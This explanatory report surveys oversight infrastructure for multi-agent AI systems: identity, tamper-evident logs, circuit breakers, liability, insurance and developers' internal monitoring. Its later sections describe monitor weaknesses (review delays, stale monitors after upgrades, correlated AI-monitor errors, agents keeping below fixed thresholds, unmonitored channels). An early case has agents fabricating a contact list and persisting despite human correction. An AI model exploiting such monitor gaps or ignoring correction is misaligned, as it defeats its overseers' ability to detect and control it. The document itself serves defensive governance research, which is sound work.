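# Timing of oversight infrastructure for capable multi-agent AI systems

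## What does it mean to build oversight first?

Oversight infrastructure for AI agents consists of the technical systems, shared protocols and institutions, outside the agents themselves, that let people see what agents do, attribute it to someone, stop it and remedy any harm. Examples include a tamper-proof log, a registry of which company answers for which agent, a switch that halts a runaway process and a body that investigates accidents. Many plans for keeping groups of AI agents safe combine several such safeguards in layers, which engineers call defence in depth. Any one layer may fail, but the plan holds as long as the layers do not all fail for the same reason. Such plans describe what the layers should do, and whether the layers will be in place by the time the groups are capable is a separate question of timing.

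### Agents, groups and what a group can do

An AI agent is a large language model joined to software that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step towards a task, the software carries out the step through a tool such as a search engine or a code editor, and the result goes back to the model as new input. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, does not count a system without this loop as an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes agents from chatbots, which interact only with their users, and from ordinary software, which needs its instructions spelled out. An agent acts directly on the world, for instance by using a flight-booking site, and can work from vague instructions.

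A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. They may do this through messages, requests between programs, or shared files that they read and write. The agents may be many copies of one design, each with its own history and task.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, gives the example of someone who wants a financial analysis of a company. Agent A, the orchestrator, assigns the work. Agent B searches for market news and the company's filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code on those figures to look for trends, and Agent A writes up the result. In this example, the four agents together produce a report that none of them could have produced alone.

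So "capable" has to describe the group. Neither testing one member nor counting the members is enough to tell what the group can do. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budget equal and varying only the underlying model and the way the agents were organised. On financial analysis, groups with a central coordinator scored up to 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task set in a game, where each step constrains the next, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Extra agents also tended to lower the score wherever a single agent already got more than about 45% of the tasks right. The exact figures apply to 2025 models, and the researchers' formula for predicting performance explained little more than a third of the variation, but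 whether adding agents helped or hurt depended heavily on the task.

Tomašev and colleagues go much further, arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do any task that people routinely do) might first appear in a network of narrower agents. They call this "patchwork AGI". The hypothesis concerns a future network far larger than today's, but two of its features bear on timing even for smaller groups. First, a group's capability may have no clear moment of arrival, because nobody releases it as a product. Second, that capability could jump when someone introduces a better orchestrator, even without a new model. A plan to finish the safeguards before the next model comes out would not account for such a jump.

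### Why watching each agent is not enough

Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a group chat and a file system. In mid-2025, while four of the agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. When o3 asked for someone to look it up, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file named like a real mailing list. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents spent more than eight hours each over four days on the search, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

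The original error was a fabrication of the kind that single agents routinely produce. It lasted because of the shared file, and an inspector who examined only one of the later searchers would have seen an agent behaving sensibly on the evidence it had. Kim and colleagues measured a related effect. In groups whose members worked independently and unchecked, errors grew 17.2-fold by the final output. When a central coordinator checked the work first, they grew 4.4-fold. Changing only how the agents were organised greatly reduced the amplification but did not eliminate it.

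Speed makes this worse, because agents can produce decisions faster than people can read them, and the volume rises with the number of agents. Reviewers who face a constant queue of requests begin to approve them by reflex, so the human check can stop working long before anything visibly goes wrong. Agents that share a design also share its flaws, so a hundred copies can make the same mistake at once, which rarely happens in a team of human employees.

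Investigators may also be unable to blame an outcome on a particular agent, and Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why: the record may have gaps, the decisive step may be hard to pick out of a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions, which they call "diffuse causation". Suppose that C rounds the revenue figures, D treats the rounded figures as exact, and A drops a caveat to save space. Each choice is defensible, but the report misleads its reader. Better logs help with the first two problems, but in cases of diffuse causation even a perfect log would show only that the agents caused the harm together. Tomašev and colleagues describe the same difficulty using an older phrase from the ethics of organisations, the "problem of many hands".

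This view has reached the mainstream. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats the stability of multi-agent systems as a separate principle. It advises companies to test for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, even if each agent has passed its own evaluation. It also describes the principle as one of the most recently developed in agent governance.

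### What overseers have to do, and how far they can reach

Chan and colleagues use road safety to explain the difference between changing agents and building around them. Driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras change the road and affect whoever is driving. Agent infrastructure, their equivalent of the road, consists of technical systems and protocols external to the agents that attribute actions to someone, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. Oversight infrastructure is a somewhat broader term because it also includes institutions such as regulators and accident investigators.

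Reid and colleagues describe four practices that depend on oversight infrastructure. Attribution means finding out which agent produced an outcome and which person or company stands behind that agent. Authorisation means making sure that each agent acts within a mandate someone gave it, including when it passes work on. If agent A may read confidential accounts and agent B may not, B should not be able to get them by asking A. Oversight, in the narrower sense used here, means keeping the agents' activity visible to people who can understand it and intervene. Evaluation means establishing that the whole group is fit for its purpose, before and during use.

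How hard these are depends on who governs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents share. In the simplest setting, one organisation runs everything, such as a bank that owns A, B, C and D. In the second, several organisations work under agreed rules, as when the bank rents C from a data supplier under contract. The third is the open internet, where B might start taking information from agents whose owners the bank cannot identify.

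| Practice | One organisation | Several, under agreed rules | The open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The owner keeps complete logs and gives every agent its own identity | Participants sign their logs and join them across company boundaries | Nobody has the standing to issue identities to all agents |
| Authorisation | The owner checks permission at each important step | Rules add a cooling-off period, because one party cannot reverse a deal alone | Nobody can order a stray agent to shut down everywhere |
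| Oversight | Reviewers see everything and can halt it | Each company sees its own agents; a shared monitor has to watch the whole | Agents' messages may drift into forms that people cannot read |
| Evaluation | The owner tests the assembled group | Participants test their agents together | The other agents are unknown, and old tests go stale |

A company can move from one column to the next just by deciding to deploy in a different setting, without any advance in capability. It can even move without noticing. A customer-service system built for human customers becomes a multi-agent system on the day a customer sends an agent to deal with it. Safeguards that were adequate the day before may no longer be, although nobody has changed the system. A claim that oversight is in place therefore applies only to a particular setting.

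### Four senses in which a safeguard can exist

Building oversight first also depends on what "in place" means. People say that a safeguard exists when someone has proposed it, built it, switched it on where the agents run, or shown that it works. These steps can be years apart.

The layered scheme of Tomašev and colleagues is a proposal that combines market rules, baseline safety for each agent, monitoring and regulation. A published technical standard is further along than a proposal because it fixes the details, but somebody still has to run the service it describes. For example, digital credentials would let one agent check another's identity on the open internet. Reid and colleagues write that the standards for them are mature, but that there is no widely trusted body to issue the credentials.

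Oversight infrastructure counts as built if a company could install it today. Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, for example, each offer services that give agents an identity and protect their credentials, though we can't tell from this how many agents have one. Casper and colleagues find that practice has converged most on attribution, but that compliance is uneven. Some popular agent systems ignore robots.txt, the small file in which a website's owner tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone, and the file protects nothing when a visitor disregards it. They judge that many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods, which means the failure was in not using methods that had already been built.

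A shared safeguard can also be partly switched on, when only some of the parties have adopted it. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent's identity number is useful only if the other parties recognise it, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes helps even the first company that installs it.

A safeguard can be running and still fail. Reid and colleagues imagine a company that authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000. During a negotiation lasting several days, a manager realises the limit is wrong and lowers it to $10,000 in the company's access system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above $10,000. An audit that checked only whether the company had a spending control would have passed it. To learn whether a control works, someone has to try to make it fail. For human review, Reid and colleagues suggest adding known-bad outputs to the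 approval queue at the normal workload and counting how many the reviewers catch. Even a good score applies only to the conditions tested, so a result from inside one company does not carry over to the open internet.

Much disagreement about timing comes from mixing up these senses. A vendor who says agent identity is solved may mean that a product is on sale. A critic who says it does not exist may mean that nobody can trace an agent arriving from outside, and both can be right. For the same reason, estimates of lead time, the time from deciding to build a safeguard to having it work in use, are too short if they end at the first working version. If a safety plan relies on a layer to catch a capable group's failures, only the last sense is enough, though meeting an earlier one is evidence that the layer may eventually meet the last.

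### Before, alongside or after

Building oversight first means having a safeguard working before any group of agents can do what the safeguard is meant to control. People can instead develop safeguards and capabilities together, using experience with each generation of agents to inform the safeguards for the next and accepting some risk along the way. They can also build a safeguard only after an accident or loss has shown the need for it.

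Agents can gain a capability before anyone uses it. For example, a developer may have a group of agents that can move money between banks long before it lets them do so. A gate is a rule that agents may not be used in a given way until a stated safeguard is working. With a gate, the safeguard can be finished after the agents gain the capability, but before they are used that way.

The order also need not be the same for every safeguard. Chan and colleagues suggest that infrastructure for distant capabilities could wait, such as a device that binds agents to agreements, which is most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex ones. Reid and colleagues favor building other safeguards early on the open internet: identity systems, monitoring of whole agent populations, and circuit breakers (automatic rules that slow or halt activity when a measurement crosses a threshold). They argue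 that these are cheaper to build early and may be impossible to add once agents operate there at scale.

The same safeguard can fit all three orders, depending on what "exist" means. For example, researchers might propose it years before the capability, a company might build it as the capability develops, and everyone else might switch it on after a disaster. Anyone looking back could then cite it as a success for whichever order they favour. The date that counts is when the safeguard was working where the agents, aircraft or banks were operating.

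## What layers would the oversight have, and which depend on which?

Tomašev and colleagues propose 27 safeguards for groups of AI agents and sort them into four layers: market design, baseline agent safety, monitoring and oversight, and regulation. They designed the scheme for a patchwork AGI, and the reasons for expecting one explain its structure.

### Why general capability might come from a network

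The patchwork hypothesis starts from the fact that AI models have uneven skills. A model that reasons at doctoral level on one problem can make a trivial mistake on an easier one. Agents in a network can pass each task to whichever agent is best at it or has the right tools, so the network can make up for each agent's weaknesses. General ability would then belong to the network as a whole, much as a research institute can take on problems that nobody on its staff could solve alone.

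Cost has the same effect. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough, and developers tune those for particular niches. Progress then comes largely from routing work better among specialized models. Shared protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, let agents find tools and each other. As these protocols make connections easier, the network can become denser, possibly faster than anyone builds the safeguards.

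The argument from uneven skills has weakened since 2025 because single models have improved quickly, although Reid and colleagues still described their abilities as "jagged" in August 2026. The argument from cost is stronger, since a company would send routine work to a cheaper agent even if one model could do everything. Neither argument is evidence that the network has formed. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026, they found organisations with several agents but few that connected them by design. The main exception was coding, where one agent starts worker agents for parts of a job. If a single laboratory built AGI first, the hypothesis would be wrong about the order of events, but Tomašev and colleagues think their framework would still apply once several such systems interacted.

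Since nobody would announce a patchwork AGI, one proposal is to look for signs of it in the network. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best coalition of agents completes, how fast new partnerships produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of closely connected agents form. All three measures require a record of which agents worked together and on what. Without it, people might not be able to tell that a group had become capable, so they could not check whether the other safeguards were in place beforehand.

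### The four layers

The market-design layer consists of the rules under which agents deal with each other. Tomašev and colleagues describe agents buying and selling services in a virtual economy that its operators separate, at least partly, from the open internet. The rules would give every agent an identity, record its transactions and tie its permissions to a registered role such as "data analyst". They would also charge agents for harm to others. For example, an agent that adds text to a shared database would pay a fee based on how much of the text the database already holds. The fee would be high for text that was 95% redundant, because such text makes everyone else's searches more expensive and less accurate. Before taking on a high-stakes task, an agent would have to deposit a bond, which it would lose if an independent overseer found malice or negligence.

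Baseline agent safety is the set of entry requirements for each agent. An agent must withstand hostile inputs, stop when an authorised person or system tells it to, stay inside its own restricted environment and leave a trail that people can audit. Certifiers would retest agents periodically as the tests improve.

The third layer, monitoring and oversight, is used to detect problems across the whole market that the rules did not prevent. It includes automated risk tracking, trained people with the authority to intervene, teams that attack the system to find its weaknesses, and tools for reconstructing incidents.

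Regulation applies to all of this from outside the software. It covers legal liability, technical standards, insurance, international agreements, and limits on how much computing power or influence one group of agents may accumulate. It also has to specify who runs the central parts of the system, since anyone who captured those parts could switch off or misuse the safeguards.

Only some of the layers act as barriers that a failure meets one after another. An agent's own safeguards may block a bad action before it happens, and a circuit breaker may halt a run of bad actions within seconds. A liability rule instead encourages owners to take more care beforehand because they expect to pay for damage, but this works only if they believe someone could trace the damage to them. The monitoring layer draws its data from the market layer, so it will miss whatever the market fails to record.

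### Nine tools and who has to adopt them

Chan and colleagues sort safeguards by function. Attribution tools connect actions and other information to agents and their owners, interaction tools shape how agents deal with the world, and response tools detect and repair harm. The researchers list nine safeguards and say the list is incomplete.

| Function | Tool | What it does | Can one firm use it alone? |
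|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Ties an agent or its actions to a person or company | Inside its own systems; outsiders need a way to check the tie |
| Attribution | Certification | Vouches for an agent's properties, such as which tools it can use | No, others have to trust the certifier |
| Attribution | Agent ID | Labels one running copy of an agent and can carry its certificates | No, others have to recognise the label |
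| Interaction | Agent channel | Gives agents a separate entrance to an online service | Any service can open one, but it covers only the agents that use it |
| Interaction | Oversight layer | Flags risky actions and lets someone step in | Yes |
| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Sets common rules for messages between agents | Among its own agents; otherwise both sides need the same protocol |
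| Interaction | Commitment device | Enforces a promise, for instance by holding money in escrow | No, the other party has to accept it |
| Response | Incident reporting | Collects and analyses reports of harm | Only for harm that the firm can see |
| Response | Rollback | Undoes an agent's action | Yes, for actions in its own systems |

The two schemes overlap a good deal. The market layer's identities and self-enforcing contracts reappear here as attribution and interaction tools, and incident reports would feed the monitoring layer. Chan and colleagues leave out training and other changes to the agent itself, so their scheme has little that corresponds to baseline agent safety. The four-layer scheme has no counterpart to rollbacks. Its 27 safeguards include ways to stop agents and compensate victims, but none to reverse a completed action.

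Chan and colleagues use "oversight layer" to mean a single tool, much narrower than any of the four layers. One part of it detects when an agent needs outside intervention, and the other lets a person or a trusted program supply information or reject the action. A bank can install one for its own agents without asking anyone else. It can also roll back an agent's action on its own if the action stayed inside the bank, for example by restoring the old version of an overwritten customer record. Reversing a payment to another company requires that company's cooperation. Chan and colleagues expect some resistance, since a merchant whose sales may be reversed cannot easily predict demand.

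A company can log everything its own agents do and cap what they spend, but it cannot log a supplier's agents or cap the activity of a whole market. A company acting alone can therefore get some version of most safeguards, but only within its own operations.

A common agent ID could show that the same agent caused trouble on two different sites, and could link a helper agent to the agent that created it. Services today often recognise a visiting program by a login token, but each token works for only one service and can do neither of these things. A common ID would do both only if the sites and the agents' operators adopted it.

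Even wide adoption would not make every tool reliable. The company TRUSTe often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them, and research that Chan and colleagues cite found that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it did not. One tool can also weaken another. If users know they can reverse an agent's mistakes, they have less reason to watch the agent, and the people who run the rollback system bear the cost. Chan and colleagues suggest charging users part of that cost through insurance premiums or deductibles.

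### From identity to insurance

In both proposals, liability and insurance depend on attribution, which in turn depends on identity and logs. Both also need live measurements for circuit breakers to work.

The earlier financial report example can show how the first chain works. Suppose the bank rents Agent C from a data supplier to extract figures from company filings. The finished report overstates a company's revenue, the bank makes a loan based on it, and the borrower defaults. The bank wants the supplier to pay.

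It first needs to know which agent produced the figure. Tomašev and colleagues would give every agent an unforgeable identifier, such as a public key. The agent signs its messages with a private key, and anyone can check the signature against the public one. A central directory lists each public key alongside the agent's verified legal owner, and agents that create other agents would pass on this link to the owner. The owner's name need not be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it when someone has a legitimate claim, as internet providers do with their customers' details in criminal investigations.

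Each running copy of the agent needs its own identifier, because a label for the design alone would not show which copy acted. The supplier may run hundreds of copies of C for different clients, and only one of them read these filings. Linking each copy to an owner matters just as much, because a reputation system that treated every agent's endorsement as independent would let one person supply hundreds of them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, according to Reid and colleagues.

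Next, the bank needs a record of what the agents did and a way to check that nobody has altered it. Tomašev and colleagues propose a ledger that people can add to but not edit. The software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one used to compute the next hash, so anyone who checks the chain can see the change. To hide it, the forger would have to recompute every later hash, and that fails if an outsider has kept a copy of a recent one.

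Such a log is tamper-evident, but it can still contain a statement that was false when it was written. For logs that span several companies, Reid and colleagues recommend that each company sign the part covering its own agents. The signature commits the company to its version of events, which is then harder to change later, but it does not prove that an action happened. The log also has to record more than the agents' outputs. If the bank could see only Agent C's wrong figure, it could not tell whether C had misread a good document or Agent B had given it a bad one.

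Attribution needs both identity and logs. The bank needs a log to see what C did and an identity to find out who owns C and whom to approach. Reid and colleagues call such safeguards foundational controls because other safeguards don't work without them.

Liability relies on attribution, though a court may be able to skip some of the causal detail. Tomašev and colleagues point to corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity without blaming a particular employee, and suggest building similar legal structures for groups of agents. The supplier's contract could likewise make it answerable for everything C does. That would help when causation is diffuse and no single agent is at fault. But however good the law is, the bank has no one to sue if nobody can connect C to a legal owner.

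Insurance comes last because insurers have to estimate how often agents fail and how much the failures cost. They can learn this from past claims, which depend on attribution. Chan and colleagues add another source, records of how often human reviewers reject an agent's actions. With this data, insurers can charge careless owners more or refuse to cover them, and a market that required insurance would then keep out agents whose owners couldn't get it.

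Because of this order, some of the lead times add up. Lawyers can draft liability rules while engineers build the ledger, but insurers cannot collect reliable claims data until attribution works in use. The chain is also hard to start, because much of the demand for identity would come from liability and insurance, which cannot work without it. Reid and colleagues note that a commercial platform has no incentive to issue identities to agents it does not control. Someone may therefore have to require identity, or pay for it, before liability and insurance create that demand.

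### From measurements to circuit breakers

Circuit breakers depend on a different kind of information, and they need it much sooner. Reid and colleagues describe a market, such as household energy, in which a few companies sell much the same service and many customers use agents to find the best deal. When one company cuts its price slightly, many agents switch to it at once. The company responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents, each still doing what its user wants, all move to the next-cheapest seller, which does the same.

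Recognising the cycle requires a view of the whole market, so systemic-risk monitoring combines data on transactions, dependencies and information flows from all the participants. In the energy market, one useful measure might be the share of customers who switch within the same few minutes. No single company holds the data for that, so the market's rules have to require participants to share it. Investigators who read a complete log a week later could explain the episode, but they would be too late to stop it.

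The circuit breaker compares the measurement with a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues suggest possible triggers such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or a burst of newly created tools. They want the response to come in steps. The system might first raise transaction fees or slow down the fastest agents, and pause all non-essential activity only as a last resort. A halt would send the case to analysts, who would classify the problem and, if necessary, contain it before normal operation resumed.

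The stop command works only if it reaches everything that is running. An agent may have handed parts of its job to other agents, which can carry on after it stops. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the system to track every process that an agent starts or delegates. Reid and colleagues add time limits, so that a helper agent shuts down by itself if the command never arrives.

Setting the threshold is also difficult. Ordinary busy periods will trip the breaker if it is too low, and the breaker will act only after the damage if it is too high. Operators can build the mechanism before agents arrive in large numbers, but they may have to adjust it afterwards because they can learn what normal activity looks like only by observing it. Tomašev and colleagues also want some trigger conditions to stay hidden and change over time, because agents may learn to keep just below a fixed limit.

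A circuit breaker depends less on agent IDs than a court does, because it can halt an entire market without knowing who owns any of the agents in it. But IDs would let it stop just the agents causing trouble, and operators may be less hesitant to use it if the other agents can keep working.

### What a shared fault costs

Engineers usually justify layers by multiplying their miss rates, the share of failures that each layer misses. If the layers fail independently, the product is the share that gets past all of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that despite this simple arithmetic, "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

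How much protection the layers provide depends heavily on whether they fail together. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, the combined failure rate is 10%, the same as for a single technique.

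To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of the four layers misses 10% of failures. If the layers are independent, 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 of all failures get through, or 1 in 10,000. Now suppose the shared logs are missing in 5% of cases, which disables three layers: the market rules that rely on records, the monitoring that reads them and the regulation that depends on them as evidence. Only the safeguards inside each agent still work, and they miss 10%. These cases alone let through 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 of all failures, or 1 in 200. The other 95% of cases add less than 0.0001.

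| Situation | Share of failures that gets through |
|---|---|
| Four independent layers | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three independent layers, with the fourth never built | 1 in 1,000 |
| Four layers, with shared logs missing in 5% of cases | About 1 in 200 |
| Four layers, with no shared logs at all | 1 in 10 |

On these numbers, leaving out a layer lets through ten times as many failures, while occasionally losing the logs lets through about fifty times as many. Losing the logs in only about 0.9% of cases would do as much harm as leaving out a layer. A missing foundation, such as the logs, is therefore more harmful than a missing layer. It is also easier to overlook, because all four layers would still appear on a list of safeguards.

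*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a paper on lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, shows that when safety barriers are each reliable, even a small common cause can account for most of the cases in which they fail together. One remedy it describes is to give the barriers different sensors, signal paths or power supplies. For agents, this could mean a monitor that takes some measurements directly from the payment system, so that it keeps working when the agents' own logs fail.

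Oversight layers can share a way of thinking as well as missing logs. In a well-known test of software reliability, Knight and Leveson had separate programmers write versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. The failures of these versions also overlapped substantially. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An AI monitor may therefore miss the errors that the agents it watches are prone to make, even if another company built the monitor.

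The 10% for baseline agent safety may be optimistic for a similar reason. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for training or designing safe AI systems and tentatively concluded that many of their weaknesses overlap. Most of these techniques would belong to baseline agent safety in the four-layer scheme, so a developer who used several of them could get less protection from that layer than if each technique had different weaknesses.

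The invented figures can rank problems, but they cannot predict how often a real system would fail. For instance, regulation does not catch a fixed share of failures, and missing logs would weaken some safeguards without disabling them. Tomašev and colleagues say the layers would be robust enough if the failures of their components were largely uncorrelated, but they admit that many of the measures are "yet to be fully developed in practice". Until people build the safeguards and run them together on the same agents, nobody can measure how often they fail together, so their independence remains an assumption.

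## How much of this oversight exists today?

As of December 2026, companies have built some version of almost every safeguard that Tomašev and colleagues or Chan and colleagues describe, but mostly for their own agents. Agents from different companies can already find each other and exchange work, but most tools for tracing, halting and correcting what they do together are still drafts or proposals.

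The table gives the furthest stage each safeguard has publicly reached: proposed, built, switched on or shown to work. "Switched on" means some organisations use the safeguard, though many may not. No safeguard in the table has reached the last stage, because there are few public tests of these safeguards on groups of agents.

| Safeguard | Inside one company | Between companies | Main gap between companies |
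|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Switched on | Partly switched on | A trusted body to connect agents with their owners |
| Communication protocols | Switched on | Switched on | Oversight features that everyone on the protocol uses |
| Logging | Switched on | Proposed, with shared formats in draft | Records that join up when work changes hands |
| Live monitoring | Switched on, often with a delay | Proposed | Someone who can see the whole network |
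| Circuit breakers | Built, mostly as fixed limits | Proposed | Shared measurements to trigger them |
| Incident reporting | Switched on at leading developers | Switched on in California, for developers of the most advanced models | Reports from ordinary businesses |
| Rollback | Built for some kinds of action | Proposed | The other party's consent |
| Technical standards | In draft | In draft | Agreed tests for groups of agents |
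| Law | Partly in force | Partly in force | Duties that cover most agents |

The 2026 Singapore Consensus gives a similar ranking. Casper and colleagues find the most convergence in attribution, which increasingly relies on credentials made for agents. They describe communication protocols as the layer that deployments across organisations are coming to depend on. Tools for detecting and remedying harm are less mature, and most monitoring software works only inside a single system. Much of their evidence comes from developers' own documents, so it shows what companies have built more reliably than how many customers use it or how well it works.

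### Identity and logs

Of the cloud identity services mentioned earlier, Google's ties each agent's credentials to the environment where the agent runs, so a thief cannot use them elsewhere. Alibaba's records each time someone creates, changes or retrieves a credential. Nvidia announced its own platform in September 2026, which combines software controls on running agents with optional monitoring by hardware, according to *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026). Monitoring by separate hardware could reduce the problem of shared faults, since a flaw in the agents' software would not necessarily disable it.

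Some identity checks also work between companies. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs each web request it sends, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, offers a service that checks such signatures. An online shop using the service can therefore tell a real ChatGPT agent from an impostor.

The signature shows that the request came from OpenAI's service, but the shop would still have to ask OpenAI who sent the agent. If that agent was acting on a request from another company's agent, the shop would also have to trace the request through that company, which may not sign anything. Several standards groups therefore want credentials to name both the agent and the person or company it acts for. When an agent uses its user's login, the shop's log identifies only the user.

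China's government has proposed something close to the central directory that Tomašev and colleagues want. In May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China called for a registration platform where people could look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates. A national committee is drafting standards for agents' identity codes. Even a complete Chinese register would not settle how to identify agents from other countries.

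Companies commonly log an agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs internally, but keeping track of work that moves between companies is harder. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for software monitoring, is developing a common vocabulary for agents' actions so that people can read different companies' logs together, though this would not oblige anyone to share their logs. Casper and colleagues make whoever runs the orchestrator responsible for keeping a group's records coherent, but agents that meet on the open internet may have no common orchestrator.

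### The connections came first

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, in November 2024. Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other, in April 2025. Both spread before there was any shared way to oversee the agents they connected.

Incentives probably explain much of this order, and they could have produced it without anyone deciding that oversight should come second. A developer who adopts MCP benefits at once, because one connection method works with every tool that supports it. An agent ID is of little use to its first adopters until other companies recognise it.

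Shared work on agent identity was still at an early stage in early 2026. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for logging in to websites, had published a white paper on the subject in October 2025 as a call to action. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was still asking companies basic questions, such as how a business might identify its agents and what information an identity should contain. The questions appeared in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. In a submission to NIST in March 2026, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a mismatch between what people expect of identity systems for agents and what anyone has implemented.

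According to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), Doug Cossa, a senior US intelligence official, said in August 2026 that the government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies. NIST was still working out design principles in late October, when it published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that agent identity was also a recurring theme at a November meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Tracing how agents delegate work was the topic of a "birds of a feather" session, where engineers discuss whether a problem is ready for a formal working group. Two years after MCP's release, the group was still discussing how to take on this basic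 part of oversight.

NIST has also started with the easier settings. According to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, NIST's project does not aim to cover outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may. A company would meet such agents on the open internet.

Engineers can build on existing work. NIST is considering established standards such as OAuth, which many websites use to let one service access a user's account on another. NIST also wrote that many of the difficulties with agents have troubled identity systems for decades. Engineers can quickly adapt the solutions they already have, but some of these problems remain unsolved. One is tracing responsibility through a long chain of delegation, which Flanagan counts among the older problems that agents now present at greater speed and scale.

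MCP also shows that people can add oversight to a protocol after it spreads. Agents that use it can now carry credentials limited to a particular task and user, and an extension lets a company control which tools its agents may reach through its existing login system. These controls only help with agents whose owners adopt them, and owners whose agents already have working connections have little reason to do so.

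### How developers watch their own agents

Developers of the leading AI models use agents to write and test in-house software, sometimes including the systems that train and evaluate later models. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied this practice in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, using three hazard-analysis methods from older safety-critical industries. They based their picture of a typical developer on public documents, mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, so their analysis covers controls as developers describe them. They did not confirm that the hazards they identified occur in practice.

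A typical monitoring system has three stages. An AI model reads the record of an agent's session, including its reasoning and tool calls, and flags suspicious behaviour. Other software then filters and summarises the flagged cases, and people examine a small share of them. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its monitor covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic and had escalated roughly 1,000 cases of moderate severity over five months, about seven a day. At Anthropic, people reviewed around thirty summaries a week. These numbers are small only because software has already discarded nearly everything else, so the quality of the whole system depends heavily on that software.

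Both companies review sessions after they end, and OpenAI reports a delay of about 30 minutes. If an agent finishes a change to shared code at noon, a colleague approves it at 12:10, and the monitor flags the session at 12:30, the code has already been in use for 20 minutes and other agents may have built on it. Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the people who approve code mostly decide without the monitor's score. Longer tasks increase the delay. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that staff often gave its Mythos Preview model tasks lasting hours or a day, and a monitor that runs only after a session ends would not detect a problem until such a task was over.

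Developers do have controls that act sooner. Staff normally review code before it joins the shared codebase, and agents usually need permission for commands outside an approved list. Some agents run in restricted environments, and automated checks can block certain actions as they happen. But these controls have weaknesses too. Agents submit code with an explanation of what it does, and Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reviewer will tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently.

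A monitor can also become outdated when a company switches its agents to a new model, because their behaviour changes immediately but the monitor is still tuned to the old model. This is most likely to happen when staff get early access to a model, before the company has finished testing it or adapted the monitor. So even a developer that already has monitoring can introduce new capabilities before the oversight for them each time it upgrades, as happened with MCP and A2A.

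Oversight can also weaken without an upgrade. The same company policies set the agents' permissions, the rules for reviewing code and the thresholds at which the monitor raises an alert. Staff who are tired of false alarms or under pressure to work faster may gradually relax all of these. Each change can look sensible, but the controls weaken together, so the company loses the protection that separate layers should give.

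Outsiders also cannot easily tell who would act on a warning. Carlucci and colleagues found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the published arrangements. For example, the documents name a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but none that can withdraw that approval or pause or restrict a model. Each company may well have given someone these powers, but a regulator could not check this from the public record.

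For groups of agents, the monitor also has to cover how they communicate. In one of Anthropic's research projects, agents work in parallel and share their findings and code. Anthropic has argued that its agents communicate mainly through text that it monitors, but it concedes that models will discover channels it doesn't monitor. A monitor that reads every session could still miss a problem that can be seen only by comparing several sessions.

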